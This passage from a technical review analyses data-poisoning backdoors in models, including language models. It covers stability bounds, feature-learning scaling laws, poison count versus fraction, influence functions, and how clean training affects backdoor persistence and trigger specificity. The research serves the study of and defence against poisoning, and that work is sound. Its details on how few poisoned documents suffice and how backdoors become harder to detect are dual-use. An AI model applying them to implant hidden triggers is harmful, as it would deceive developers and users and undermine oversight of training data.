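If this view is right, developers cannot remove poisoning by making training more stable without losing accuracy on rare but genuine data. In Feldman's example with ten classes, 5,000 subpopulations under Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples, the lowest possible error is about 1.8%, and capping memorisation scores at 1/2 adds about 1.5 points. That cap would do little against 250 poisoned examples. The one-at-a-time argument keeps their combined influence below 1 only if uniform stability is below 1/250. Feldman's formula then gives an added error of at least 3.3 points, or 7.9 points with only 10,000 training examples. These figures count only the subpopulations seen once, although a learner this stable would need at least 100 examples to raise the probability of an unpredictable label from 10% to 50%.

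Khaddaj and colleagues use Feldman's argument to criticize certificates based on voting, which tolerate only a few poisoned examples if the models are to stay accurate. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) describes a related conflict for a learner that cuts off extreme values in the data. A low cutoff discards rare but genuine signal, while a high one gives poison more influence. With the best cutoff and ample data, the excess loss grows as ε^(2−2/q), where ε is the poison fraction and a smaller q means a heavier tail. Halving the poison cuts the excess loss to about a quarter when the tail is very thin, but only to half when q is 2. This result is about average loss on clean data, so it supports the general trade-off but doesn't predict when a backdoor will work.

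One objection is that a backdoor and a rare fact may use different kinds of capacity. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) distinguishes the memorisation that Feldman considers necessary from excess capacity, meaning freedom beyond what the learning problem requires. A learner could in principle memorise every genuine rare example and still have no capacity for a backdoor. But it would have to separate genuine rare examples from poisoned ones, which may not be possible from the training examples alone.

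Filtering might supply the missing information. *TraceGuard* (2026) relies on a small set of poisoned examples having to pull the model towards one behaviour strongly enough to have an effect despite the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and remove the examples that seem to support it. In one test with 1.5% of the images poisoned, they removed 10% of the training set and retrained the model. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%.

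However, at least 85% of the images they removed were genuine. Removing them did little harm on a dataset with ten broad classes, but it could do more where rare patterns matter. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since each new picture of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is equivalent to finding and deleting the corrupted examples. A filter that uses only the training examples therefore faces the same problem as the learner.

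Provenance, the record of where each document came from, adds evidence that the text lacks. If 250 documents with the same strange string come from accounts created in one week, a developer has a reason other than rarity to exclude them. A fact about an obscure village may be just as rare, but its sources might include a census and an old newspaper. Filtering by provenance would let developers keep a learner that responds to rare patterns while keeping attackers from supplying them. It works less well when an attacker spreads documents over many established sites, or when a genuine fact has only one obscure source.

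## The view that the cause lies in which features are learned

A stability bound limits how far one example can move a model, whatever that example contains. Yet a model trained the same way may learn one trigger from a few dozen examples and fail to learn another from thousands. This suggests a rival explanation, in which a backdoor attack succeeds if the model can easily learn an internal feature that responds to the trigger and little else. Seddik and Seddik give an explicit version of this view, using a model small enough to solve exactly.

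### A neuron and three clusters

The data come from two equally common classes, each clustered around its own centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of the positive class, moves those points some distance in the trigger's direction and relabels them as negative. The training data then consist of three clusters, two clean and one poisoned, with the same Gaussian scatter. If k of the n training examples are poisoned, π is 2k/n.

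The model is a single "quadratic neuron":

f(x) = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c

It classifies x as positive if f(x) is above zero. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second measures how far x lies along a direction u and squares the result. Training sets w, b and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label, which is 1 or −1, over unlimited data.

Seddik and Seddik compare training without feature learning, where b is zero and only the linear classifier remains, to training with it. In the second case, training also sets b, and u points towards the trigger after an adjustment for the scatter of the data.

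Let A be the strength of the trigger and S the distance of each class centre from the midpoint, both in standard deviations of the scatter. For a strong trigger that has nothing to do with the difference between the classes, and a small π,

attack success rate = Φ(−S + q(1 + 2S²)/S)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The number q rises from 0 towards 1 as the attack gets stronger:

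- without feature learning, q = πA²/(πA² + 2)
- with feature learning, q = πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4)

To keep the same success rate with less poison, the attacker has to hold πA² constant without feature learning and πA⁴ constant with it. The required trigger strength A therefore scales as π^(−1/2) in the first regime and as π^(−1/4) in the second. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be 10 times as strong without feature learning but only 3.2 times as strong with it. Feature learning does not raise the highest possible success rate, which is about 98.5% in both regimes when S is 1.5. Clean accuracy barely changes in either regime because, to first order, the gain in one class cancels the loss in the other.

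### Where the fourth power comes from

The poisoned points lie A standard deviations out in the trigger's direction. A linear classifier trained by least squares gives that direction a weight proportional to its association with the label, which is πA. At test time, the trigger moves an input by A in the same direction, so it changes the output in proportion to πA · A = πA².

The squared term is about A² on the poisoned points, so training gives it a coefficient b proportional to πA². A triggered test input again makes the term about A², so the effect on the output is proportional to πA² · A² = πA⁴. The effect grows as the fourth power of A because the trigger's strength is squared both when the model learns the detector and when the attacker uses it. By the same reasoning, if a feature responded to the trigger as A^d, the trigger's strength would need to grow as π^(−1/(2d)). With a larger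 d, the required strength therefore grows more slowly as poison becomes rarer.

This derivation assumes that the neuron has already learned the trigger. To test this, Seddik and Seddik also trained u, with π at 10%. The trained u reached between 64% and 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger, and the attack's success rate was within three percentage points of the best achievable. A partial overlap is often enough, because the fourth-power effect dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, or 3% when π is one in a million. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions would typically have an overlap of only 1%. But the test used far more poison than the pretraining attacks did, so it is weak evidence that a network would learn the trigger direction when poison is as rare as it was in those attacks.

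### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the two laws on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image collections: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the mean and covariance of each pair of classes and fitted the quadratic neuron to 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian distributions with those values, not to the images themselves. They then searched for the trigger strength that gave a success rate of 60% or 90%. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4 on all four datasets. In a separate comparison, a neural network needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction when its features were trainable than when they were frozen.

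With π at 1% and the weakest trigger in the paper's tables, the attack on MNIST succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. The theory predicts equal accuracy on clean data, but the feature-learning model classified 97% of clean MNIST points correctly and the linear model 85%, so the models must have differed in more than their response to the trigger. On the synthetic data, the attack with the same trigger strength succeeded 8% of the time in both regimes. This fits the formulas, in which feature learning multiplies the trigger's effect by about 1 + A²/2 when the amount of poison is small. That factor is 1.5 when A is 1 and 13.5 when A is 5.

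The smallest π in these tests, 1%, corresponds to about 50 poisoned points among 10,000. That share of the training data is roughly 3,000 times the share that the 250 documents made up in the largest pretraining run, so extending the laws to language models means extrapolating far beyond the tested range.

### What the laws imply for a fixed count

Seddik and Seddik describe their result as the theoretical counterpart of the finding by Souly and colleagues that the poison count need not grow with the data, but their own formulas support a weaker claim. If the poison count k stays fixed while the dataset size n grows 20-fold, the poisoned fraction π falls 20-fold, and the trigger must become about 4.5 times as strong without feature learning or 2.1 times as strong with it. If the attacker keeps the same trigger, k must grow in proportion to n in both cases.

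The next table shows the number of poisoned examples needed for 90% success when S is 1.5 and the trigger is 20 standard deviations long. The two dataset sizes are those of the smallest and largest pretrained models, assuming that documents are as long as the average poisoned document.

| | 7.1 million documents | 155 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Without feature learning | about 56,000 | about 1.2 million |
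| With feature learning | about 280 | about 6,100 |

Feature learning reduces both requirements 200-fold but does not change the roughly 20-fold difference between the two datasets. The GPT-3.5-turbo runs conflict even more clearly with this prediction. With a fixed trigger, a dataset 100 times larger should have needed 100 times as many poisoned examples, but the observed threshold at most roughly doubled.

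The theory could still be compatible with a nearly constant number of poisoned examples if triggers are very strong. For a trigger strength of 100 standard deviations, the formula with feature learning predicts that only about 10 poisoned examples among 155 million would be enough. Real learners may be unable to identify the trigger from so few. The number needed would then depend on how many examples it takes to learn the trigger at all, and it would start to grow with n only at much larger datasets. Seddik and Seddik cannot calculate that minimum because they assume unlimited data, and they leave finite samples to future work.

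The formulas also do not produce a steep threshold. If 250 poisoned examples gave 90% success with S at 1.5, then 100 would still give about 71%. Because the theory describes one neuron at the exact minimum of its loss, it does not include the effects of model size, learning rate or the order of training examples.

### Strength and direction of the trigger

Other work on simple classifiers helps explain what "strength" means here. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, studied linear regression on random data whose labels have nothing to do with the inputs. With almost no penalty on large weights, the trigger moves the average output by

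2A²θ/(1 + A²θ)

where θ is the poison fraction of the whole training set. Success again depends on the fraction times the square of the strength, as in the linear regime of Seddik and Seddik.

In both theories, the attacker uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time. A real attacker may have less freedom at test time, since a sticker on a road sign has to stay small. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore fix the test trigger and vary only the training strength. For classifiers with a fixed set of features, they prove that the learned response to the trigger rises with training strength and then falls. When the trigger in the poisoned examples is very strong, a small weight is enough to fit them, and that weight has little effect when the test trigger is weaker. An 18-layer image-recognition network showed the same rise and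 fall on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues' formula predicts that the response peaks at a training strength roughly proportional to the poison fraction to the power −1/2, with a height roughly proportional to the square root of the fraction. So if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grow 20-fold, the response is about 4.5 times weaker even at the best training strength. They also include noise from finite samples, which accounted for about 20% of the variation in predictions in their CIFAR-10 example. But they assume that the number of features grows along with the number of examples, so their theory does not show what happens when only the clean data increase.

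Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, count an attack as successful only if the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink as fast as a clean model's errors do. For Gaussian data and a fixed poison fraction, they prove that the square of the trigger's length must then grow in proportion to ln n. This growth comes from their standard for success, not from dilution. The standard becomes stricter as the clean model improves, so the triggered inputs must overlap less and less with the clean ones.

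Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the error for triggered inputs becomes uninformative as the poison fraction shrinks, because it contains the model's ordinary error divided by that fraction. They note that for a smooth target and p input features, ordinary error often falls with training set size n as n^(−2/(p+2)). With ten features and a fixed poison count, the bound then grows as n^(5/6). They leave open what happens as the fraction approaches zero, but conjecture that the answer depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

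Both groups conclude that the best trigger direction is the one in which clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula measures a trigger's strength in standard deviations of the clean data, so a shift of a given length is stronger where the data vary less. They also write that triggers are easier to implant in directions of large variation, which contradicts the formula. Wang and colleagues prove that if the clean data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any length works there at a fixed poison fraction. Seddik and Seddik exclude this case by assuming some scatter in every direction, but a string that never occurs in clean text is much closer to the case they exclude than to the one they analyze.

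### Theories in which the count matters

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derives a formula that can turn into either kind of law. It describes kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example, and which matches very wide networks whose features stay fixed. Suppose that k nearly identical poisoned examples dominate the prediction near the trigger. On the usual scale, where an example's similarity to itself is 1, they change the output on a triggered input by

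similarity × attacker's label × k/(k + λn)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty on complicated functions. Granziol's model can respond to its inputs in far more complicated ways than the earlier toy backdoor with a penalty, but the last factor is the same. This is therefore again a fraction law if λ stays fixed and a count law if λn stays fixed, so a count law does not require feature learning.

The most direct count law comes from *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, which proves that one poisoned example can be enough. For a linear classifier, training minimises

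½‖f‖² + C × (sum of the losses on all examples)

The attacker inserts one example of length r in a chosen direction, then triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of that example to a test input. If clean examples also have a component in that direction, each may counteract the poisoned one, and the length that suffices for the attack grows in proportion to n. If they have no component in that direction, any length above 1/√C suffices, regardless of the number of clean examples.

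A short extension covers weaker poison. In an unused direction, k identical examples of length r do the work of one strong example if

k > 1/(Cr²)

This threshold does not contain n because the formula sums the losses, which has the same effect as holding λn fixed. Someone attacking a classifier of numerical data can make r very large. Attackers on language models can't increase the strength of a word without limit, so they have to rely more on k.

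The paper extends the attack to networks with several layers under further assumptions, including that training moves the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values. This limit makes the theorem's setting closer to one with fixed features than to the feature learning Seddik and Seddik describe.

None of these formulas explains why success rises so steeply near the threshold. Training a feature and its output together might. Consider a detector with an input weight a, which sets how strongly it responds to the trigger, and an output weight b, which sets how strongly it promotes the attacker's behaviour. The model's response to the trigger is ab, and the attacker wants it to be 1. With squared loss and step size α, each poisoned example changes the weights as follows:

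a ← a + 2αb(1 − ab)

b ← b + 2αa(1 − ab)

If α is 0.01 and both weights start at the same small value, with ab = 0.001, the response is about 5% after 100 poisoned examples and 96% after 250. The response does not depend on n, provided that clean examples never activate the detector and nothing else shrinks the two weights. The constants were chosen to place the rise where the pretraining runs had it, so the match is not evidence for the mechanism. The S-shape does not depend on that choice. While the response is small, each poisoned example multiplies it by about 1 + 4α, because a larger a makes b grow faster and a larger b makes a grow faster. The single-weight backdoor considered earlier instead learns fastest at the start.

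*SilentCall* reports a pattern that resembles this curve. Once training had installed a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples did not determine how strong it was. No experiment seems to have tested directly whether the threshold in language models occurs because two layers strengthen each other.

The table shows how the required count changes when the dataset grows 20-fold and the attacker keeps the same trigger.

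| Setting | Quantity that must be large enough | Change in the count needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seddik and Seddik, no feature learning | kA²/n | 20 times as many |
| Seddik and Seddik, feature learning | kA⁴/n | 20 times as many |
| Granziol, λ fixed | k/(λn) | 20 times as many |
| Granziol, λn fixed | k/(λn) | none |
| Linear classifier, unused direction, summed loss | Ckr² | none |
| Two-weight detector, one pass | αk | none |

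### Complicated triggers need more examples

Part of the variation in poison counts may come from the rule that decides which inputs count as triggered. That rule can be the presence of one word or a combination of several conditions. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a model with a working backdoor is also a classifier for this rule. An attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data therefore needs as many labelled examples as the training procedure needs to learn the rule. In the worst case, that number grows with the VC dimension of the possible rules and does not depend on the amount of unrelated clean data, as in Manoj and Blum's formula.

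Kaneko fine-tuned four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 whole numbers. Under the simple rule, a list counted as triggered if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the complicated rule, a list counted as triggered if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Accuracy is the average of the accuracy on triggered lists and the accuracy on untriggered lists, so guessing gives 50%.

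| Triggered training examples | Simple rule, Qwen2.5-7B | Complicated rule, all four models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 58% | 48–51% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 49–52% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 50–51% |

Accuracy on the simple rule rose with the number of lists, even though the poison fraction stayed at a tenth of the training data. The total amount of training rose too. With the complicated rule, the models memorised poisoned examples without acquiring a backdoor. They correctly classified 82% to 87% of the lists they had trained on but did no better than chance on new ones.

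In a second experiment, the backdoor was meant to respond only if an input contained all of a set of chosen strings. The number of examples needed to reach 95% accuracy rose as the set grew from one string to ten. This may be one reason why the backdoor in *SilentCall*, which had to compare a date with a chosen year, needed so many more examples than some single-string triggers did. The behaviour it had to learn was also more complicated, so the trigger rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

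### Large near the trigger, small elsewhere

Granziol's formula connects this view to stability theory. Its similarity factor, which depends on the features, determines how strongly the poison affects each input. For one common kernel, the factor is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is now the distance between an input and the poisoned examples and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly similarity fades. An input at distance ℓ receives 61% of the full effect, and one at distance 3ℓ receives 1.1%. Uniform and average stability both limit this effect, but uniform stability has to cover the most similar input, while average stability mostly reflects ordinary inputs with a similarity near zero.

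Feature learning can change how similar inputs are to each other within the network. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poison, Granziol found that adding the trigger moved images from every other class into a compact region near the target class in the network's last layer of features. Two photographs with little in common can thus become nearly identical to the classifier once both carry the trigger, which lets a few poisoned examples affect all images with the trigger. Granziol also tested a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input. It weakened the attack but reduced test accuracy, and in the kernel model it always worsens the fit to the training data.

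The two views differ in what they predict about which attacks will work. A uniform-stability bound is the same for Kaneko's simple and complicated rules, because the inputs, labels and training procedure are the same and the bound covers every possible example. Greater stability can even accompany more successful attacks. A stronger penalty on large weights improves the stability bound for ridge regression, but Granziol and Flynn found that it tended to raise the attack's success rate in settings similar to those of MNIST with about 1% poison. Success depends on whether the trigger's effect on the prediction outweighs the noise, and a penalty can reduce the noise more than it reduces the trigger's effect.

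Feature learning may well explain why k* differs so much between triggers, but it probably doesn't explain why k* hardly depends on n. In the formulas that contain n, k* depends on it because of how training weighs or repeats examples and whether clean data use the trigger's direction. An experiment could separate the effects of feature learning and the training schedule by training one network with frozen features and another with trainable ones, using the same trigger and number of passes, while the clean data grow a hundredfold. If feature learning keeps k* nearly constant, only the frozen network should need more poisoned examples as the data grow. If the training schedule is responsible, k* should stay nearly constant for both networks but be higher for the frozen one.

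## Do poisoned examples add up, and does clean data undo them?

The training schedule can keep k*, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, nearly constant only if clean data does little to undo the effect of the poisoned examples. Most of the bounds described so far limit the influence of one example and multiply that limit by k, the number of poisoned examples. But attacks fail with a few poisoned examples and succeed with somewhat more, as if most of the effect came from the later ones.

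### What each poisoned example adds

The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama runs shows this unevenness. For a training set of 10,000 examples, it gives these success rates.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Added by the last five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 1 point |
| 10 | 11% | 10 points |
| 15 | 33% | 22 points |
| 20 | 55% | 22 points |
| 25 | 70% | 15 points |
| 30 | 78% | 8 points |

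The first poisoned example adds about 0.02 percentage points to the success rate, and the fifteenth adds almost 5. A bound on influence has to cover the largest contribution, so it must allow that much for every example. The bound therefore allows 80% success after 17 examples, while the formula gives 80% only after 32. An additive bound with the right constant would be off by less than a factor of two in the number of examples here, but it would not reproduce the shape of the curve.

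Poisoned examples can also make steady progress that is hard to see in the success rate. Suppose that each one multiplies the odds of the attacker's behaviour, p/(1 − p) for a behaviour of probability p, by the same factor. If GPT-3.5-turbo answers a triggered prompt in German 0.1% of the time before the attack and 80% of the time after 90 poisoned examples, that factor is about 1.10. The first example then adds only 0.01 percentage points to the success rate, while one that arrives when success is at 50% adds 2.3 points. Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the success rate rises in an S-shape. Group privacy, the bound for several examples under differential privacy, allows this kind of growth because its limits multiply.

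The curve alone therefore can't show whether poisoned examples reinforce each other inside the model. A better test keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed and changes how training presents them.

### Examples, steps and their order

In their Pythia runs with a backdoor that switches the model to German, Souly and colleagues varied how many sequences they poisoned in a batch and how often they poisoned one. Each batch held 1,024 sequences. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in a batch, and did so at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

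At a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences whether the poisoned batches were consecutive or separated by four clean batches. It needed more poisoned sequences when the batches were denser, and denser batches reduced the number of training steps only slightly. If every poisoned sequence contributed a fixed amount, a batch with 512 of them would instead have five times the effect of a batch with 102.

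The hypothesis that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poison fits this well. Each gradient step can build on the changes made by the one before, whereas the gradients for examples in one batch are all computed at the same parameters. The way Adam rescales gradients could also explain the result, as noted earlier. In a realistic attack, poisoned documents rarely share a batch, so the number of poisoned examples is nearly the same as the number of steps on poison. The two were equal in the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, which used a batch size of 1 and a single pass over the data, so the threshold of 50 to 90 examples was also a threshold of 50 to 90 steps.

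The length of the steps also matters. When the learning rate rose 16-fold, the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 90 poisoned examples to 20. It would be expected to stay at 90 if only the number of steps counted, and to fall to about 6 if only their total length did. The result is consistent with k* falling roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the learning rate, though two settings can't establish such a law. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates.

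In a linear model of training, poison works best at the end because no clean data follows to weaken its effect. The Llama results only partly match this prediction. With a constant learning rate, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well at the end of fine-tuning, but 20 failed there, and spreading the poison evenly gave the best results overall. Fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end when less clean fine-tuning came before them. With a learning rate that fell to zero, poison at the end was ineffective because the last training steps were so small.

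Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for why earlier clean fine-tuning made the poison harder to learn. They suggest that it moved the weights to a region less receptive to the poison. But in their Pythia runs, a fourfold difference in earlier clean pretraining had no visible effect. What a poisoned example adds therefore isn't a fixed amount, because it depends on the state of the model when it trains on that example.

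### Summing the influence of single examples

Researchers have a standard tool for estimating what a group of training examples contributes, and it works by addition. Influence functions come from robust statistics in the 1970s. They estimate how some quantity f, such as the loss on a triggered input, would change if training left out certain examples, without retraining the model:

predicted change = ∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(w; zᵢ)

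Here w denotes the trained model's parameters, the sum runs over the removed examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, including any penalty. H measures how sharply this loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The estimate for a group is exactly the sum of the estimates for its members, because the same H⁻¹ multiplies every gradient.

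Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested these sums on logistic regression, a simple convex classifier. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of similar examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained the model without each group in turn. Ranking the groups by these sums closely matched ranking them by the actual effect of removal, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. But the sums usually underestimated the size of the effect, sometimes by a lot.

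The toy backdoor with a penalty shows why. Its weight on the trigger is u = k/(k + λn), which is 0.71 for 250 poisoned examples when λn is 100. Removing all 250 lowers it to 0. The influence function estimates each example's effect as (1 − u)/(k + λn), so the sum over all 250 is u(1 − u), or 0.20, well below the actual drop of 0.71. The sum is too small because each estimate assumes the other 249 examples remain, and they would keep the weight almost unchanged. Koh and colleagues prove that this kind of underestimation occurs when the group consists of copies of one example, which is close to what an attacker inserts.

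Starting from the clean model gives the opposite error. The first poisoned example raises u by about 0.01, and multiplying that by 250 predicts a u of 2.5 instead of 0.71. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, used a sum that starts from the clean model to predict how vulnerable a classifier is. They raised the poisoned examples' weight in the training loss from 0 to 1 and measured how fast the loss on triggered inputs starts to fall, which equals the sum of the examples' influences.

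For convex classifiers, the slope tracked the success of the backdoor. For neural networks, the exact formula for the slope was unstable, so Cinà and colleagues estimated it by comparing a weight of 0 on the poisoned examples with a weight of 0.01. All eight networks had slopes between 0.995 and the maximum of 1, but the attack success rate ranged from 42% to 95%. Two networks had the same slope to four decimal places, yet the attack succeeded 42% of the time on one and 88% on the other. In these networks, the effect of a small weight was therefore a poor predictor of the effect of full weight.

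Newer methods are designed to account for interactions between examples, which a plain sum leaves out. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add a term for every pair of examples in the group. For near-identical examples, the number of pairs grows as the square of the group's size, so the correction soon matters. On six combinations of small models and datasets, the corrected estimates matched retraining substantially better than plain sums did. The researchers also used the method to choose instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence did worse than choosing at random, since such examples tend to resemble each other. Adding the pairwise term gave the best results on five of seven tasks.

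Whether two poisoned examples help each other in this sense depends on the measure. If each adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, together they raise the success rate by more than the sum of their separate effects when the rate is below 50%, and by less when it is above. But they always reduce the loss on the attacker's output by less than the sum of their separate reductions.

Sums can also mislead when examples in a group have opposing effects. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that a total near zero may hide large effects that cancel out, and find larger errors in groups whose members differ more. They tested only small classifiers. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) raises a related problem with searching for the most influential examples. Ranking examples by their individual scores ignores their interactions,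 so such a search could miss 250 interchangeable poisoned documents. No one appears to have compared summed and interaction-aware estimates by retraining a backdoored language model.

The evidence counts against any account in which a poisoned example contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. It doesn't contradict uniform stability, whose bound for k examples only has to cover the largest contribution at any stage. It favours accounts in which one step of learning builds on another, such as the detector whose two layers strengthen each other and the view that gradient descent learns any rare pattern slowly. The density runs support these accounts best, because they changed how the poison was arranged and didn't rely on the shape of a success curve.

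### What clean training removes

Souly and colleagues also tested how long a backdoor lasts after poisoning stops. They took three Pythia models, poisoned with different mixtures until the attack almost always worked, and trained each on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps (about 3.6 billion tokens). The attack's success rate fell slowly and unevenly. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single rate of decay can't describe both.

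In a further run, they trained a nearly finished model on five fully poisoned batches and then completed its pretraining on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training removed about the same amount. The strongly convex theory of Hardt and colleagues instead predicts that every step removes the same share of what is left. A loss with many different curvatures could produce the slower decline, because clean training would quickly undo changes in the steep directions and hardly touch those in the flat ones. This explanation is tentative because the success rate is an indirect measure of what remains in the parameters.

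Clean training also made the backdoor more specific to its trigger. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for strings that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing so, while the real trigger kept working. This helps the attacker because the backdoor is harder to discover by accident.

Fine-tuning could erase a backdoor almost completely. When the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate on Llama to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Yet poison spread through a dataset of 100,000 examples worked about as well as in one of 1,000. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose, for simplicity, that each poisoned example adds the same amount, and that clean training shrinks the total by a factor of e for every τ examples. If k poisoned examples are spread evenly over n, the effect left at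 the end equals that of

k × (τ/n) × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

fresh ones. As in the one-pass bound under strong convexity, the result depends on the count while n is well below τ and on the fraction once n is far above it. The threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo rose by a factor of at most 1.8 between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, which requires τ to be at least about 75,000. With τ at 75,000, poison spread through 100,000 examples keeps 55% of its effect, but poison that comes before 100,000 clean examples keeps only 26%. With a steep threshold, that difference can decide whether the backdoor works.

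The content of the clean data matters even more. In a simulation of safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned copies of GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers. These examples contained no trigger but directly opposed the behaviour the attacker wanted. Between 50 and 100 of them, about as many as the poisoned examples that had installed the backdoor, brought the attack's success rate below 30%. In the Llama runs, 100,000 unrelated examples had erased the backdoor. The models and behaviours differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the difference is too large to ignore.

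### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In some experiments, adding clean data helps implant the backdoor. The main experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* uses poisoned examples that never show the attacker's behaviour. A copy of the model Qwen3-8B, told to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on those lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers.

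That experiment relies on faint traces that a model leaves in its own output. Ordinary poisoning does not, so the team repeated the experiment with a more familiar backdoor, in a small network that had already learned to classify all ten handwritten digits from MNIST. The researchers put a white patch in the bottom right corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The training set also contained 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then tested whether the patch would make the network classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, even though no images of those digits had been poisoned.

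Without further data, the network did so 9.8% of the time. With 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 added, it did so 60.5% of the time, and it labelled at most 0.3% of the unpatched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Because the number of training steps was fixed, adding the clean images cut the number of times the network trained on each poisoned image from about 38 to about 8, yet the backdoor grew stronger. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

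The results on the digits 0 to 4 show why the kind of clean data matters. The patch worked almost every time on these digits, with or without the added images. But without them, the network also classified 83.5% of the unpatched images of these digits as 7. It had learned to label low digits as 7, a rule that fits the poisoned images as well as one based on the patch. Clean images of low digits contradict this rule but are consistent with the patch rule.

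*Homeopathic Learning* offers a regression model of this process. With k poisoned and m clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the learner attributes to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qm))

The similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one is q, between 0 and 1. A penalty on large weights discourages the learner from attributing the behaviour to the trigger, with strength c, and to the task, with strength a. The model assumes that a is much smaller than c, because the task is the more prominent feature. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the trigger's share from 5,000 poisoned examples is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

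L cannot exceed k/(k + c), however much clean data one adds, so the number of poisoned examples, k, still sets a ceiling. This is the formula for the toy backdoor with a penalty, with c in place of λn. With 250 poisoned examples and the same constants, the ceiling is 14%. In the experiments, the backdoor also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Among 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones never produced German answers, 500 produced them in up to 21% of responses on average, and 1,500 in up to 78%.

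Near that minimum, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned lists, the German rate peaked between 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists, but it never passed 2% when there were 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the peak stayed between 42% and 62% for up to 400,000 clean lists.

Batch size also mattered, which complicates the idea that k* is a number of steps. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, batches of 256 produced a weak backdoor in two of three runs. Batches of 16, 32 or 64 never produced one, although they gave the model more separate steps on poisoned examples. When the signal in each example is faint, a step on a single poisoned example may have no lasting effect. Results also differed by optimiser. In tests on another model, Adam with weight decay installed the backdoor. Plain stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm in the theorems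 of Hardt and colleagues, never did, though those runs may have been too short.

The runs on Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such strengthening, probably because their training sets already contained enough contrast for the model to single out the trigger, so adding more had little effect. Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example for Llama with a harmful question that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers. The same holds for *SilentCall*, where each poisoned conversation had a harmless counterpart available.

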